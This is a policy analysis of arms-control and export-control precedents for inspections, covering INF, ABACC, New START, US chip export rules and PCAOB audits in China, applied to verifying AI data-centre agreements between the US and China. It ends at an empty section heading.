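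The two posts were more alike in form than in purpose. The plant at Votkinsk was still assembling a permitted missile that resembled a banned one, so the Americans had a practical reason to watch its gate. The United States had no such factory, so the treaty let Soviet inspectors watch a plant in Utah that had formerly helped to make a banned missile. The Soviet Union gained little evidence there that it could not have obtained otherwise, but it gained an equal presence on American soil.

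Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the Soviet Union accepted larger cuts and more initial inspections than the United States in return for equal rights. Each side could make 20 short-notice visits a year at first, then 15, then ten. But the initial check of declarations covered almost every listed site, and the Soviet Union had more than 100 of these to about 30 for the United States, so American teams made far more of the initial visits. By mid-1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

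Reciprocity also made the inspections weaker than Washington had first proposed. Early in 1987 the Reagan administration asked for the right to inspect suspect sites almost anywhere at short notice. When the Soviet government showed it was willing to agree, American defence and intelligence officials realised that Soviet inspectors could do the same at sensitive American sites, including private contractors'. The administration withdrew the proposal that summer. An American negotiator who wanted to inspect Chinese military computing halls would face the same concern from the Pentagon about inspections of American sites.

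The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, extended inspections to long-range missiles. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that the two countries had first tried inspections on intermediate-range missiles, where less was at stake, and that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. He adds that both governments agreed to tell each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. A government that refuses to disclose the address of a military data centre is therefore withholding a kind of information that the Cold War rivals agreed to share.

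American monitoring at Votkinsk ended partly because it was no longer reciprocal. American inspectors stayed there under START until the treaty expired in December 2009. By then Russia no longer kept a permanent post at an American factory, and it objected to the imbalance. New START, which took effect in 2011, had no permanent factory monitoring.

These treaties show that reciprocal terms can last for decades between rivals, but political change had already made the terms easier to accept. Mikhail Gorbachev wanted to reduce military spending and was more open to foreign inspectors than earlier Soviet leaders had been. The treaties don't show how much of the acceptance came from equal terms and how much from his wish for a deal.

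Argentina and Brazil are stronger evidence that reciprocity increases acceptance, because both had first rejected an unequal system. They had stayed out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they considered discriminatory because it let five countries keep nuclear weapons. Both enriched uranium at plants that no foreign inspector could enter. Brazil's navy ran one of these plants at Aramar in São Paulo state, as part of its submarine programme.

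The presidents of Argentina and Brazil began by visiting each other's nuclear plants in 1987 and 1988, including Brazil's naval site at Aramar. In July 1991 their governments agreed to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and set up a joint agency, ABACC, to check this. Inspectors from each country visit the other's sites, and each country appoints half of the agency's governing commission. Aramar came under inspection along with civilian plants, and the agency still operates 35 years later. Argentina joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

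Reciprocal inspection still allowed Brazil to hide the centrifuges at its enrichment plants behind panels, while inspectors measured the uranium that went in and came out. The submarine fuel comes under separate special procedures. Inspectors could similarly take measurements at the walls of a military computing hall without seeing the racks, although they would learn much less about computing from electricity than they learn about enrichment from uranium.

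Argentina and Brazil also had an easier task than the United States and China would have. Neither had nuclear weapons, their programmes were of similar size, and civilian governments had recently replaced military rule in both countries. Little of what an Argentine inspector might learn at Aramar would have helped Argentina in a war. ABACC is good evidence that a navy can accept inspectors from a neighbouring rival, but weaker evidence that armed forces preparing to fight each other would do the same.

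### Reciprocal offers that failed

Two countries can accept that inspections should be equal in number and still disagree about the number, as the Soviet Union and the United States did over a complete ban on nuclear tests. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States demanded seven, and either figure would have applied to both countries. The two governments disagreed about how many foreign visits were worth accepting for the information they provided.

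Washington needed inspections more than Moscow did and had less to lose from them. The Soviet Union was a closed country with military bases and factories that Western governments knew little about, so each inspection was also an opportunity for espionage. Soviet officials could already learn a lot about the United States from newspapers and published budgets. Daley adds that both numbers were political judgements and that neither came from a technical expert.

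A misunderstanding made the gap harder to close. Khrushchev believed, based on his diplomats' reports of talks with the Americans, that Washington would accept two to four inspections. He persuaded his colleagues to agree to that number and felt cheated when the Americans asked for eight to ten, then seven. The limited treaty of August 1963 required no inspections on any country's territory.

In 1992, President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union had kept an illegal biological weapons programme. That September, the United States, Britain and Russia issued a joint statement agreeing to reciprocal visits to biological sites. Russia accepted visits to any non-military biological site at any time, with protection for commercial secrets, and could then make comparable visits to American and British sites. The three governments left the terms for military sites to later talks.

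Western teams visited civilian sites in Russia in late 1993 and early 1994. Russian teams then visited sites in the United States and Britain, including plants owned by the drug company Pfizer. The parties never agreed on how to visit military sites, and the exchange lapsed in the mid-1990s. Russia did not open the military institutes that most worried Western governments.

Equal visits to civilian sites had settled the easier part of the problem but left military sites, the harder part, without a date or procedure for inspection. The United States and China could repeat this by exchanging visits to commercial data centres and promising to discuss military ones later. The first agreement should at least specify what inspectors may do at the boundary of a military hall, even if they can't enter it for some years.

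The visits also burdened companies that had no say in the agreement. When diplomats were negotiating an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s, the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against it for fear of losing trade secrets, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). For this reason, the same paper recommends restricting data-centre inspections to the largest clusters. A tenant such as Carlyle might object to Chinese visits even if the Army thought access to a Chinese site was a fair exchange.

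The American and Russian plan for mutual plutonium inspections failed even though it was almost perfectly symmetrical. In March 1994, US Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary and her Russian counterpart, Viktor Mikhailov, agreed that each country would check plutonium that the other had removed from dismantled warheads. Both countries had built thousands of warheads, and both had large stocks of the same material in similar containers. That summer, Russian experts tried out measurements at the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado, and American experts did the same at the Tomsk-7 plant in Siberia.

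The measurements could reveal the mass and shape of the plutonium, which both countries kept secret, so the inspections needed a separate agreement on exchanging classified nuclear information. Congress changed American law in 1994 to permit one. Russia broke off the talks late in 1995, and the planned inspections never took place. Even though the exchange would have been equal, each government still had to reveal secrets, and the security services on at least one side would not do it. Reciprocal inspections of classified computing would face the same difficulty unless the instruments hid classified information from both sides' inspectors.

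### Russia's halt to New START inspections

New START gave the United States and Russia equal limits and equal inspection rights. American and Russian teams carried out 328 inspections before the COVID-19 pandemic stopped them in March 2020. The two governments spent about a year discussing how to resume, according to *Russia Further Pauses New START Inspections* (Bugos, 2022). In August 2022, six months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the United States tried to restart inspections and Russia refused.

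Russia's *Foreign Ministry statement on the Treaty on Measures for the Further Reduction* (2022) said the American terms gave the United States "unilateral advantages". Sanctions had ended normal flights between the two countries, America's allies had closed their airspace to aircraft carrying Russian inspectors, and transit countries had tightened their visa rules. American inspectors faced no such obstacles on their way to Russia. Moscow invoked a clause that let either side temporarily exempt its facilities from inspection in exceptional cases, and promised to lift the exemption once the two sides had solved these problems.

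The complaint described real differences in travel, but Washington answered that its sanctions did not prevent Russian inspections. The halt also kept American inspectors out of Russian bases while the United States was arming Ukraine against Russia. When President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the whole treaty in February 2023, he spoke mainly about the war and Ukrainian attacks on Russian bomber bases. Unequal access was therefore probably not the main reason for the halt, but citing it let Moscow present the refusal as a defence of the treaty's principle of "parity and equality".

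Other parts of the treaty continued for a time after the inspections stopped. Bugos reports that the two sides were still exchanging data in 2022 and had sent 24,296 notifications by 18 August. These exchanges needed no visas or flights. The American government insisted that inspections resume before it would discuss a successor treaty, according to Bugos and Foye. Inspections had not resumed when the treaty expired, and no successor has replaced it.

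Under an AI agreement, Chinese inspectors might need American visas, transit permission from third countries and export licences for their instruments. If they could not get one of these, Beijing could close its own sites to American inspectors in response. The agreement could require the host to issue visas within a fixed number of days and to carry inspectors on its own aircraft if no commercial flight was available. Meters that report remotely would still provide some evidence during a dispute about travel.

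### The Uppsala count of inspection arrangements

Researchers at Uppsala University in Sweden have collected data on arms control agreements from 1959 to 2015. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues used the data in *Who Watches?* to count who carries out inspections and other checks. They found 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements, though Andersson Sundén and colleagues, using the same database, put the number of agreements at 33. Both analyses came out of a short research event in April 2026.

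The parties themselves carried out 58 of the 61 mechanisms (95%) in bilateral agreements. In agreements with more than two members, the parties carried out 53% of the mechanisms, a body created by the treaty carried out 26%, and an existing outside body carried out 21%.

This is a clear pattern, but it does not show that letting rivals inspect each other makes them more likely to accept inspection. The data cover only agreements that governments made, so they leave out failed proposals, such as the inspections that governments did not accept in 1963. To find out whether reciprocal terms did better, a researcher would need a list of what negotiators proposed, including the offers they rejected.

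The 61 mechanisms were also not all chosen independently. A single treaty can contain several kinds of visit, and American and Soviet or Russian negotiators wrote many of the best-known bilateral treaties, often by copying from the previous one, so the result may reflect the habits of those two governments. Two countries also have less need for an international inspectorate than 100 do, whatever they think of reciprocity. The number of parties could explain both the choice of inspectors and the ease of reaching agreement.

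Even when the parties inspect each other, the arrangement may be unequal in the kinds of site it covers or the secrets it exposes. The count is based only on who inspects, so it doesn't show whether either side thought the terms were fair.

### Inspectors from the rival or from an international body

When rival governments inspect each other's facilities, each gets evidence from people it trusts and can respond to obstruction by closing its own sites. Each also has to admit the other's inspectors, some of whom may work for an intelligence service. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) concludes that bilateral agreements can avoid the gridlock of larger bodies but may break down after events such as Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

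Inspectors from a rival state may also be under pressure to report what their government wants to hear. In December 1991, before the joint statement on biological sites, Soviet experts toured four American sites, including Dugway Proving Ground, where the Army now plans a data centre. Ken Alibek, a senior official of the Soviet biological weapons programme who was on the tour, later wrote that he had seen no sign of an active American weapons programme, but that his superiors wanted a report that there was one.

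An international inspectorate would have less reason to distort its findings than countries inspecting each other directly. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that governments would find its reports harder to dismiss as politically motivated. An inspectorate would also be simpler to run in a large agreement. If each of *n* countries inspected all the others, there would be *n*(*n* − 1) inspection relationships, or 90 for ten countries and 870 for thirty.

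Institutional and reciprocal inspections have also historically had different terms of access. Chennery and colleagues found that institutional inspectors tend to get access to wider areas, while parties inspecting each other concentrate on detailed checks of particular items. Institutional bodies had nine of the 13 mechanisms for challenge inspections, but only about a fifth of all mechanisms. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, institutional inspectors used remote monitoring at eight or nine times the rate of parties inspecting each other. An AI agreement would need both wide access, to look for undeclared halls, and detailed checks of chips.

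Staffing would be a serious problem for an AI inspectorate. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, and that of senior engineers at leading AI companies at $500,000 to $3 million. National governments would have some of the same difficulty, but they could borrow employees from their own AI companies. The inspected country would then have to admit engineers from companies that compete with its own, as well as officials from a rival government.

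Inspection by an international body may still expose a state's secrets to its rival. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would have the United States and China each run its own verification effort, alongside a joint technical body. That body would give both governments everything it received or produced, including declarations, monitoring data and inspection results. Both would have the same information and could check the body's conclusions. But a defence ministry that admitted the body's inspectors would have to assume that its rival would read their notes. The treaty provision that grants this access doesn't extend it to other members, who would have to place more trust in the United States and China than those two countries placed in the technical body.

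Rules that one side writes alone would also be hard for the other to accept, even if the visits were equal. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026), a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that China cannot separate an evaluation system based on American companies' closed models from the interests of those companies. The US government, in turn, gets little reassurance from Chinese safety pledges that no outsider can check. Dong thinks the two countries should jointly develop continuous and independent checks that reduce the need for trust, rather than wait until they trust each other. Joint design would particularly help make inspections equally intrusive, because each side could test a method on its own sites before the other used it there.

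Harack and colleagues take no position on whether an international institution is desirable, but they describe several arrangements between the two models. In one, member states assess each other's compliance using groups of experts from several countries, as governments already do for rules against money laundering. Another, already proposed for civilian AI, is to certify each country's own regulation. The inspected government would usually prefer this indirect method because it reveals less, while the inspecting government would prefer to see the evidence itself.

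Another proposal is a data centre on neutral territory that both governments would control jointly. Nothing could enter or leave without the consent of both, and each might keep the right to erase or destroy the machines' memory in an emergency. The two countries could move some of their computing there in equal steps. Each step would give them more reason to stay in the agreement, since a government that left might lose its chips. Neither country is likely to send classified military work abroad, so this form of reciprocity would suit the commercial part of a mixed-use site.

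### Moving from one to the other

Argentina and Brazil began with mutual inspection and then added an international body. Five months after creating ABACC, they signed an agreement with it and the IAEA. Since the agreement took effect in 1994, IAEA inspectors have worked alongside Argentine and Brazilian ones. The two countries kept direct access to each other's facilities, and other countries got assurance that did not depend on trusting either of them.

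The United States and Russia tried a similar move with weapons plutonium and failed. In 1996, after their plan for mutual inspections stalled, they began working with the IAEA on a way for its inspectors to check material from warheads. Engineers developed information barriers for this, and lawyers drafted a model agreement. The work ended in 2002 without either country putting any warhead material under the arrangement. Using international inspectors instead of the rival's did not remove the two governments' reluctance to open their weapons programmes.

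*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes creating an international AI agency in phases. The fifth phase is trial audits and inspections of data centres. The paper says the agency would more likely consist of American allies than include China, because of the general rivalry between the two countries, Chinese objections to American chip export controls, and Western fears of espionage. An agency without China could train inspectors and test methods on allied commercial sites, but it could not offer the Pentagon access to a Chinese military data centre in return for access to an American one.

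Starting with the two rivals would answer that objection sooner. Chennery and colleagues recommend that governments oversee AI laboratories under bilateral agreements while they prepare an international inspectorate. The United States and China could each start with one commercial campus of similar size, and then add meters and seals at the boundary of one military hall. International inspectors could take over routine visits as more countries joined. The two governments would probably keep the right to inspect each other's most important sites themselves, as Argentina and Brazil have done.

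### Surveys of public support

No published survey or experiment appears to have tested whether people are more willing to accept AI inspections when the other side accepts them too. The closest evidence is a February 2024 survey of 3,610 registered American voters, reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (Kull, Fehsenfeld and Lewitus, 2024). Respondents read about a treaty under which members would disclose their large AI projects and let an international agency inspect them. After reading arguments for and against, 77% wanted the United States to work for such a treaty, including 71% of Republicans and 84% of Democrats.

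The treaty in the question was reciprocal because every member would accept inspections. The researchers did not test a one-sided version, so nobody knows how much of the support depended on equal terms. The question also did not mention military data centres or Chinese inspectors. Respondents came from volunteer panels and had just read a briefing, which may make them more favourable than voters who hear about the idea from its opponents.

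The same group asked about a treaty against weapons that choose and fire on targets without human control. In 2024, 81% favoured a treaty described as including international inspections of members' weapons systems. *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Program for Public Consultation, 2025) reports that in a survey of 1,202 adults the following summer, 74% supported a treaty with an international enforcement agency. Support was still high in both parties, although the American government opposed such a ban.

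Americans also seem willing to accept international oversight of AI despite national rivalry. In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, respondents rated American dominance in AI as very important and viewed Chinese dominance very unfavourably. Yet they preferred multinational and public-private partnerships among six kinds of organisation that could manage AI systems.

Support may be weaker in China and the United States, the two countries whose agreement matters most. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Respondents chose between pairs of invented proposals that differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international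 rules. Chinese respondents preferred national ones, and Americans had no clear preference.

Across the seven countries combined, the preference for international rules was stronger for AI in warfare than for AI at work or in policing. This is mildly encouraging for inspections of defence sites, but international rules do not have to include foreign inspectors. A similar experiment could vary who inspects, how many visits each country receives and whether military halls are open, and ask the same questions in the United States and China. Asking defence officials these questions would be even more useful, because they could block an agreement that the public supported.

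## Inspection accepted in exchange for chips or market access

Governments sometimes admit foreign inspectors without getting inspections in return, because the inspecting party controls something they want. The United States has bargained this way with advanced AI chips, which American companies design, and with access to American stock exchanges. Its chip export terms are the nearest thing to an inspection system for AI compute. The dispute over stock exchange access is older and is better evidence of what a reluctant state concedes under pressure.

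### Approved data centres abroad

In October 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which decides who may export advanced chips from the United States, created a scheme that let a foreign data centre get approved once instead of needing a licence for every shipment. The Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) required the operator to agree to on-site reviews by US officials, who would look for smuggled chips and misuse of the computing. The operator also had to name its current and potential customers and describe its guards, networks and cyber defences. Its own government had to assure the US government that the technology would be used safely and securely. China and other countries under a US arms embargo could not take part.

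Approved operators were to report every six months what chips they held, when each shipment arrived, how they used the computing and who their customers were. American officials could check the underlying records on site. Applicants had to disclose any business with companies on the US list of military end users, and BIS could forbid operators to sell more than a set amount of computing to countries or organisations of concern.

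A treaty could usefully copy the host government's advance assurance, because an operator that agrees to a visit may still need its government to let the inspectors in. But the reports came so far apart that the 100-megawatt hall of H100s discussed earlier could finish four training runs of 10²⁶ operations between one and the next.

The scheme ended before anyone learned how the visits would work. A Biden administration rule of January 2025 split it into one version for American and allied companies building worldwide and another for companies building in particular countries, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). The Trump administration declined to enforce the rule, and BIS abolished the scheme in November 2026, apparently without ever announcing an approval. A shortage of staff might have limited the scheme anyway.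 In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the policy analyst Jimmy Goodrich compared checking data centres abroad without a record of where the chips are to looking for a needle in a haystack.

### Chips for the Emirates and Saudi Arabia

On 19 November 2025 the United States approved chip sales to two state-backed companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, a Blackwell model. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* says the approvals are conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and promises continuous monitoring. Based on the Blackwell figures used earlier, 35,000 chips need about 64 megawatts and could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in 33 days.

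The department did not publish the requirements, so outsiders do not know whether American officials may enter the data halls, how often the companies report, or which customers they must turn away. In January 2026, the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* called for the department to publish the requirements. American law generally keeps licence details confidential to protect the applicant's business, so a third country could not rely on these terms as proof that a Gulf site was complying with any obligation.

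The Emirates then obtained much easier terms. A rule that took effect on 10 July 2026 lets the Emirati government import advanced chips without a licence. According to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026), G42 and its subsidiary Core42 have the same privilege until 6 April 2027, when it lapses unless they have become American companies. Eight American companies, including OpenAI and Oracle, the planned operators in Abu Dhabi, have it with no end date. G42 and Core42 can also apply to extend their approval, according to the law firm Akin's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (Mondaq, 2026).

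The Emirati Ministry of Defence and armed forces count as part of the government, so they too can receive chips without a licence. State-owned companies and government contractors do not qualify automatically. The remaining military limits concern other countries. For example, an exporter still needs a licence if it knows the chips will train models for Chinese military intelligence or for a weapons of mass destruction programme in an embargoed country.

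The Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026) cites as reasons for the rule the Emirates' status as a major defence partner, its support for American operations against Iran, and its commitment to prevent diversion of American technology. Covington's detailed summary of the rule mentions no site visits. The United States could use its control over chips to demand inspections of a state-backed campus, but it also wanted other things from the same government, including military cooperation and investment in American data centres. An inspecting party that wants several things from a host may give up inspection access to get the others.

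### The November 2026 rule on data centres

The newest rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), covers computing that customers rent over the internet. It took effect on 19 November. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if the exporter knows that the site will supply a large amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or another embargoed country. The same applies to companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those countries.

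BIS sets the limit at 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 16,000, and the limit is

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips.

*US prepares licensing for AI chips for foreign data centers*, published by UA.News, reports the same estimate from TechCrunch. About 300 of the Blackwell chips, or four racks, would also reach the threshold. At 40% utilisation, 750 H100s would take more than a year to perform 10²⁵ operations, so the rule restricts customers far smaller than those training the largest models. The chips would need only about a megawatt, which satellites could not pick out in a large data centre, so BIS has to find them through business records.

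Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule requires an exporter to obtain information about how the data centre checks its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns them. If the operator cannot or will not provide it, the law presumes that the exporter knows of a forbidden use. An operator that refuses therefore risks losing its supply of chips, even if nobody can prove what its customers are doing.

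An operator also can't avoid the limit by splitting the work among sites that function as one, or by importing chips for permitted customers and later renting them to a Chinese company. BIS treats that change of customer as a new transfer requiring a licence. Operators that were already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt if the supplier reports the customer and the amount of computing. A Chinese company could still rent smaller amounts from many unconnected data centres, though it would struggle to combine them for one training run.

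Chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence whatever their use, because the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considers the risk of diversion high there. American-owned recipients are exempt, but their suppliers must report to BIS every month. BIS also warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status in the export control system.

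None of this appears to give American officials a new right to enter a foreign data centre. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises operators to write audit rights into their customer contracts, which would leave the checking to private companies. BIS could still require visits as a condition of an individual licence, but the public would probably not hear about them.

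| Terms | Reports | Entry by US officials | Military users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved data centres, 2024 (abolished 2026) | Chips, uses and customers, every six months | Operator agrees in advance | Ties to listed military users disclosed, sales to parties of concern limited |
| G42 and Humain approvals, 2025 | Required, but details unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| Emirates rule, July 2026 | Covington's summary lists none | Covington's summary lists none | Emirati forces may receive chips |
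| Data centre rule, November 2026 | Customer checks for suppliers, monthly reports in some cases | No new right apparent | Limit covers all companies from embargoed countries, military or civilian |

The limit in the last row is so broad that BIS need not determine whether a Chinese customer's work is military. But lawyers doubt that all of the rule is within the agency's powers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS once advised that export law did not cover renting computing power, and that it had asked Congress for this authority in a bill that has not passed.

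### American checks in China

The United States also sends officials abroad to carry out end-use checks. An official visits the buyer, either before BIS grants a licence or after delivery, to confirm that the buyer is genuine and the goods are where they should be. In China, these visits follow a 2004 understanding between the two governments. The Chinese Ministry of Commerce arranges each visit and sends staff along, so American officials cannot visit a company unannounced.

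End-use checks in China largely stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic, and China's commerce ministry was slow to schedule them afterwards. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could do little to the ministry, so in October 2022 it put pressure on the companies. If a government prevented a check for 60 days, BIS would begin moving the company to its Unverified List, which makes American goods harder to buy. After another 60 days, BIS would begin moving the company to the Entity List, where sellers need a licence to supply it with nearly any American goods and are usually refused. Mondaq's *Commerce Imposes Sweeping Semiconductor Export Controls On China* (2022) describes the policy as a response to the Chinese government's reported persistent refusal to schedule checks on time.

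BIS put 31 Chinese organisations on the Unverified List on the day it announced the policy. The ministry began arranging visits, and in December 2022 BIS removed about 25 Chinese companies that had passed their checks. It removed 27 more in August 2023, shortly before the US Commerce Secretary visited Beijing. The quick change suggests that the threat worked, although China was also lifting its pandemic restrictions in those months. The same threat failed in Russia, which had stopped the checks after invading Ukraine. BIS moved nine Russian companies to the Entity List in December 2022. The companies had little left to lose, since the United States had already cut off most technology exports to Russia.

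The checks in China covered companies that had a reason to cooperate because they still hoped to buy American goods. Companies that BIS had already listed for supplying the Chinese armed forces did not have that reason. Inspectors who visit a site can also confirm only that a machine was in the right place that day, and they learn nothing about customers who use it remotely.

For newer chip sales, the United States now does part of the checking on its own territory. Since January 2026, BIS has considered licences to export Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case. An independent laboratory in the United States must first test the product, and it may choose a sample from each batch, according to Pillsbury. Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of those to American customers. The buyer must describe its physical security and how it prevents unauthorised remote use. American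 officials can confirm the chips' performance and number without entering China, but they depend on the buyer for information about everything that happens after delivery.

### The dispute over company audits

China's longest dispute over foreign inspectors was about auditing. After the Enron and WorldCom scandals, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the firms, including foreign ones, that audit companies listed in the United States. Inspectors choose some of a firm's audits, read the working papers, and judge whether the firm gathered enough evidence to support its opinion on the accounts.

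Hundreds of Chinese companies listed shares in New York, but Beijing did not let the PCAOB inspect their auditors freely. It objected that the auditors' working papers might contain state secrets and that foreign officials had no right to enforce their law in China. A 2009 Chinese rule required the papers to stay in the country and Chinese regulators to lead any inspection. A securities law that took effect in March 2020 also barred companies and individuals from giving such documents to foreigners without official approval.

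The two sides tried partial solutions for years. In 2012 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought a case against the Chinese affiliates of the largest accounting networks for withholding papers in fraud investigations. The auditors could not obey one country's law without breaking the other's. A 2013 agreement let the PCAOB request documents for individual investigations but did not provide for regular inspections, and a later trial inspection did not lead to regular access either.

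In April 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed on Nasdaq, disclosed that employees had invented about $300 million of sales. Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act that December without opposition. The act required the SEC to ban trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB could not inspect the company's auditor for three years in a row. It also required companies with uninspected auditors to disclose government ownership and any Communist Party officials on their boards.

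In December 2021 the PCAOB declared that it could not inspect auditors in mainland China or Hong Kong. The SEC began naming the affected companies the following March, and by late summer it had named more than 150, including Alibaba. China had a strong reason to settle because many of these were private technology companies that had raised money from American investors. In April 2022 its securities regulator proposed dropping the requirement that Chinese officials lead inspections.

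The two governments' regulators signed an agreement on 26 August 2022. The American account was that the PCAOB would choose which firms and audits to inspect without consulting the Chinese authorities. Its staff could see complete working papers, keep what they needed and interview anyone who had worked on an audit. They could view but not copy some sensitive material, such as personal data. The Chinese regulator emphasised that the PCAOB would receive documents through it and that Chinese officials would take part in interviews. Both accounts can be true, and the agreement's wording let each government tell its public that it had protected its principle.

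More than 30 PCAOB staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong between September and November, examining eight audits by KPMG's mainland firm and PwC's Hong Kong firm. The PCAOB said its selection included large state-owned companies and sensitive industries, to which China had previously refused access. On 15 December it withdrew its 2021 finding, which stopped the countdown to a trading ban.

The inspectors found serious faults in seven of the eight audits, in which the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. In November 2023 the PCAOB fined PwC's mainland and Hong Kong firms a total of $7 million for failing to prevent staff from cheating in training tests. These embarrassing findings are better evidence of the inspectors' access than the agreement's wording, because a host that controlled what inspectors saw would probably have hidden some of the faults.

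Several of the companies most closely linked to the Chinese government left the New York Stock Exchange. Five state-owned companies announced their departure on 12 August 2022, two weeks before the agreement: PetroChina, Sinopec, Sinopec's Shanghai petrochemical subsidiary, China Life and the aluminium producer Chalco. Two state-owned airlines, China Eastern and China Southern, followed in January 2023. The companies cited the cost of a foreign listing and the low trading volume of their shares there. They did not mention state secrets, so their motives remain uncertain, but the timing suggests that Beijing preferred to withdraw them before inspections became routine.

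These companies lost little by leaving, because they also had listings in Hong Kong or Shanghai and could borrow from state banks. Inspectors could still ask for audit papers from the years when the shares traded in New York, but no new papers would come under the American rules. Three state telecom companies had left in 2021 for a different reason, an American order against investment in companies with military ties.

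The PCAOB appears not to have reversed its decision of December 2022. Congress has since shortened the period before a trading ban from three years to two, so China would have less time to restore inspections if they broke down. Chinese companies still face the threat of delisting even though China has accepted inspections. In May 2025 two leading Republicans asked the SEC to delist 25 of them, including Alibaba, over alleged ties to the Chinese armed forces. If the inspected side expects to lose its reward anyway, it has less reason to keep allowing inspections.

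### A state that can make its own chips

A government will accept inspection in exchange for chips if they are worth more to it than the secrets it risks plus whatever it could manage without them. Let *V* be the value of the imported chips, *C* the cost of exposing secrets to inspectors, and *A* the value of the best alternative. The government accepts if

*V* − *C* > *A*.

The United Arab Emirates makes no advanced chips, so its *A* is low, and Washington could probably have asked for more access than it has publicly obtained. China can use Huawei's AI chips, so its *A* is well above zero. But those chips are less capable than the best American ones, and China cannot make as many as it wants, so *A* is still below *V* for many commercial users. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* notes that since 2014 Beijing has aimed to lead the world in every part of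 the semiconductor supply chain by 2030. American leverage would shrink as China approached that goal.

*C* also differs between sites in the same country. It is moderate for an online retailer's data centre and very high for a military one, so the military site would give up imported chips first, much as the state-owned companies gave up their New York listings. A Chinese government that bought American chips on condition of inspection could put them in commercial data centres and reserve Huawei chips for the armed forces. Inspectors would then have good access to the commercial data centres, where a violation would matter least.

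Inspections that cover only imported chips could miss a large amount of computing. Suppose a country has computing equal to a million H100s, 30% of it on domestic chips. Even if inspectors account for every imported chip, the domestic chips, equivalent to 300,000 H100s, could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about ten days at 40% utilisation. The supplier could demand a declaration of domestic chips as a condition of the deal, but the buyer would probably refuse to include military ones, and the supplier would have no sales records to check the declaration against.

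Heavier monitoring can also drive the buyer away. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking and remote shutdown features in the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that the chip had such features, but Beijing later discouraged companies from buying it. American lawmakers want exported chips to report their location, and the Senate's annual defence legislation included a bill requiring this, according to Mondaq (2026). Location reports would help find smuggled chips, but they might also persuade China to buy fewer chips and do more of its computing on hardware that the United States cannot track.

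China has leverage too. In September 2025, BIS extended its trade restrictions to companies at least half owned by companies already on its restricted lists. On 9 October, China announced new limits on exports of rare earths, metals needed for magnets and electronics. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea, China suspended those limits and the United States suspended its ownership rule for a year, according to Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* (2025). BIS has since extended the suspension, according to PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2026). If Washington threatened to withhold chips until China opened its military sites to inspectors, Beijing could threaten to withhold rare earths from American factories. Mutual inspection or no inspection would then be more likely than inspection of China alone.

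A supplier has the most leverage before delivery, even over a host that depends on imports, because installed chips keep working whether or not the host admits inspectors. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that the dependence can reverse once American companies have much of their computing in a foreign country, since the host could then threaten their access during a dispute. The Emirates' rule keeps some pressure on G42 because G42's approval expires. An agreement could do the same by releasing chips in batches, with each batch sent only after a satisfactory visit to the halls that received the previous one.

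The supplier also has to honour the deal. In August 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security announced that foreign-owned chip factories in China would lose a standing approval that let them import American equipment without individual licences. It called the approval a loophole and did not accuse the factories of breaking its conditions. A government that is offered chips in return for inspections would have reason to ask for a fixed term during which the supplier could stop deliveries only for a violation.

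## When access is refused or inspectors misuse it

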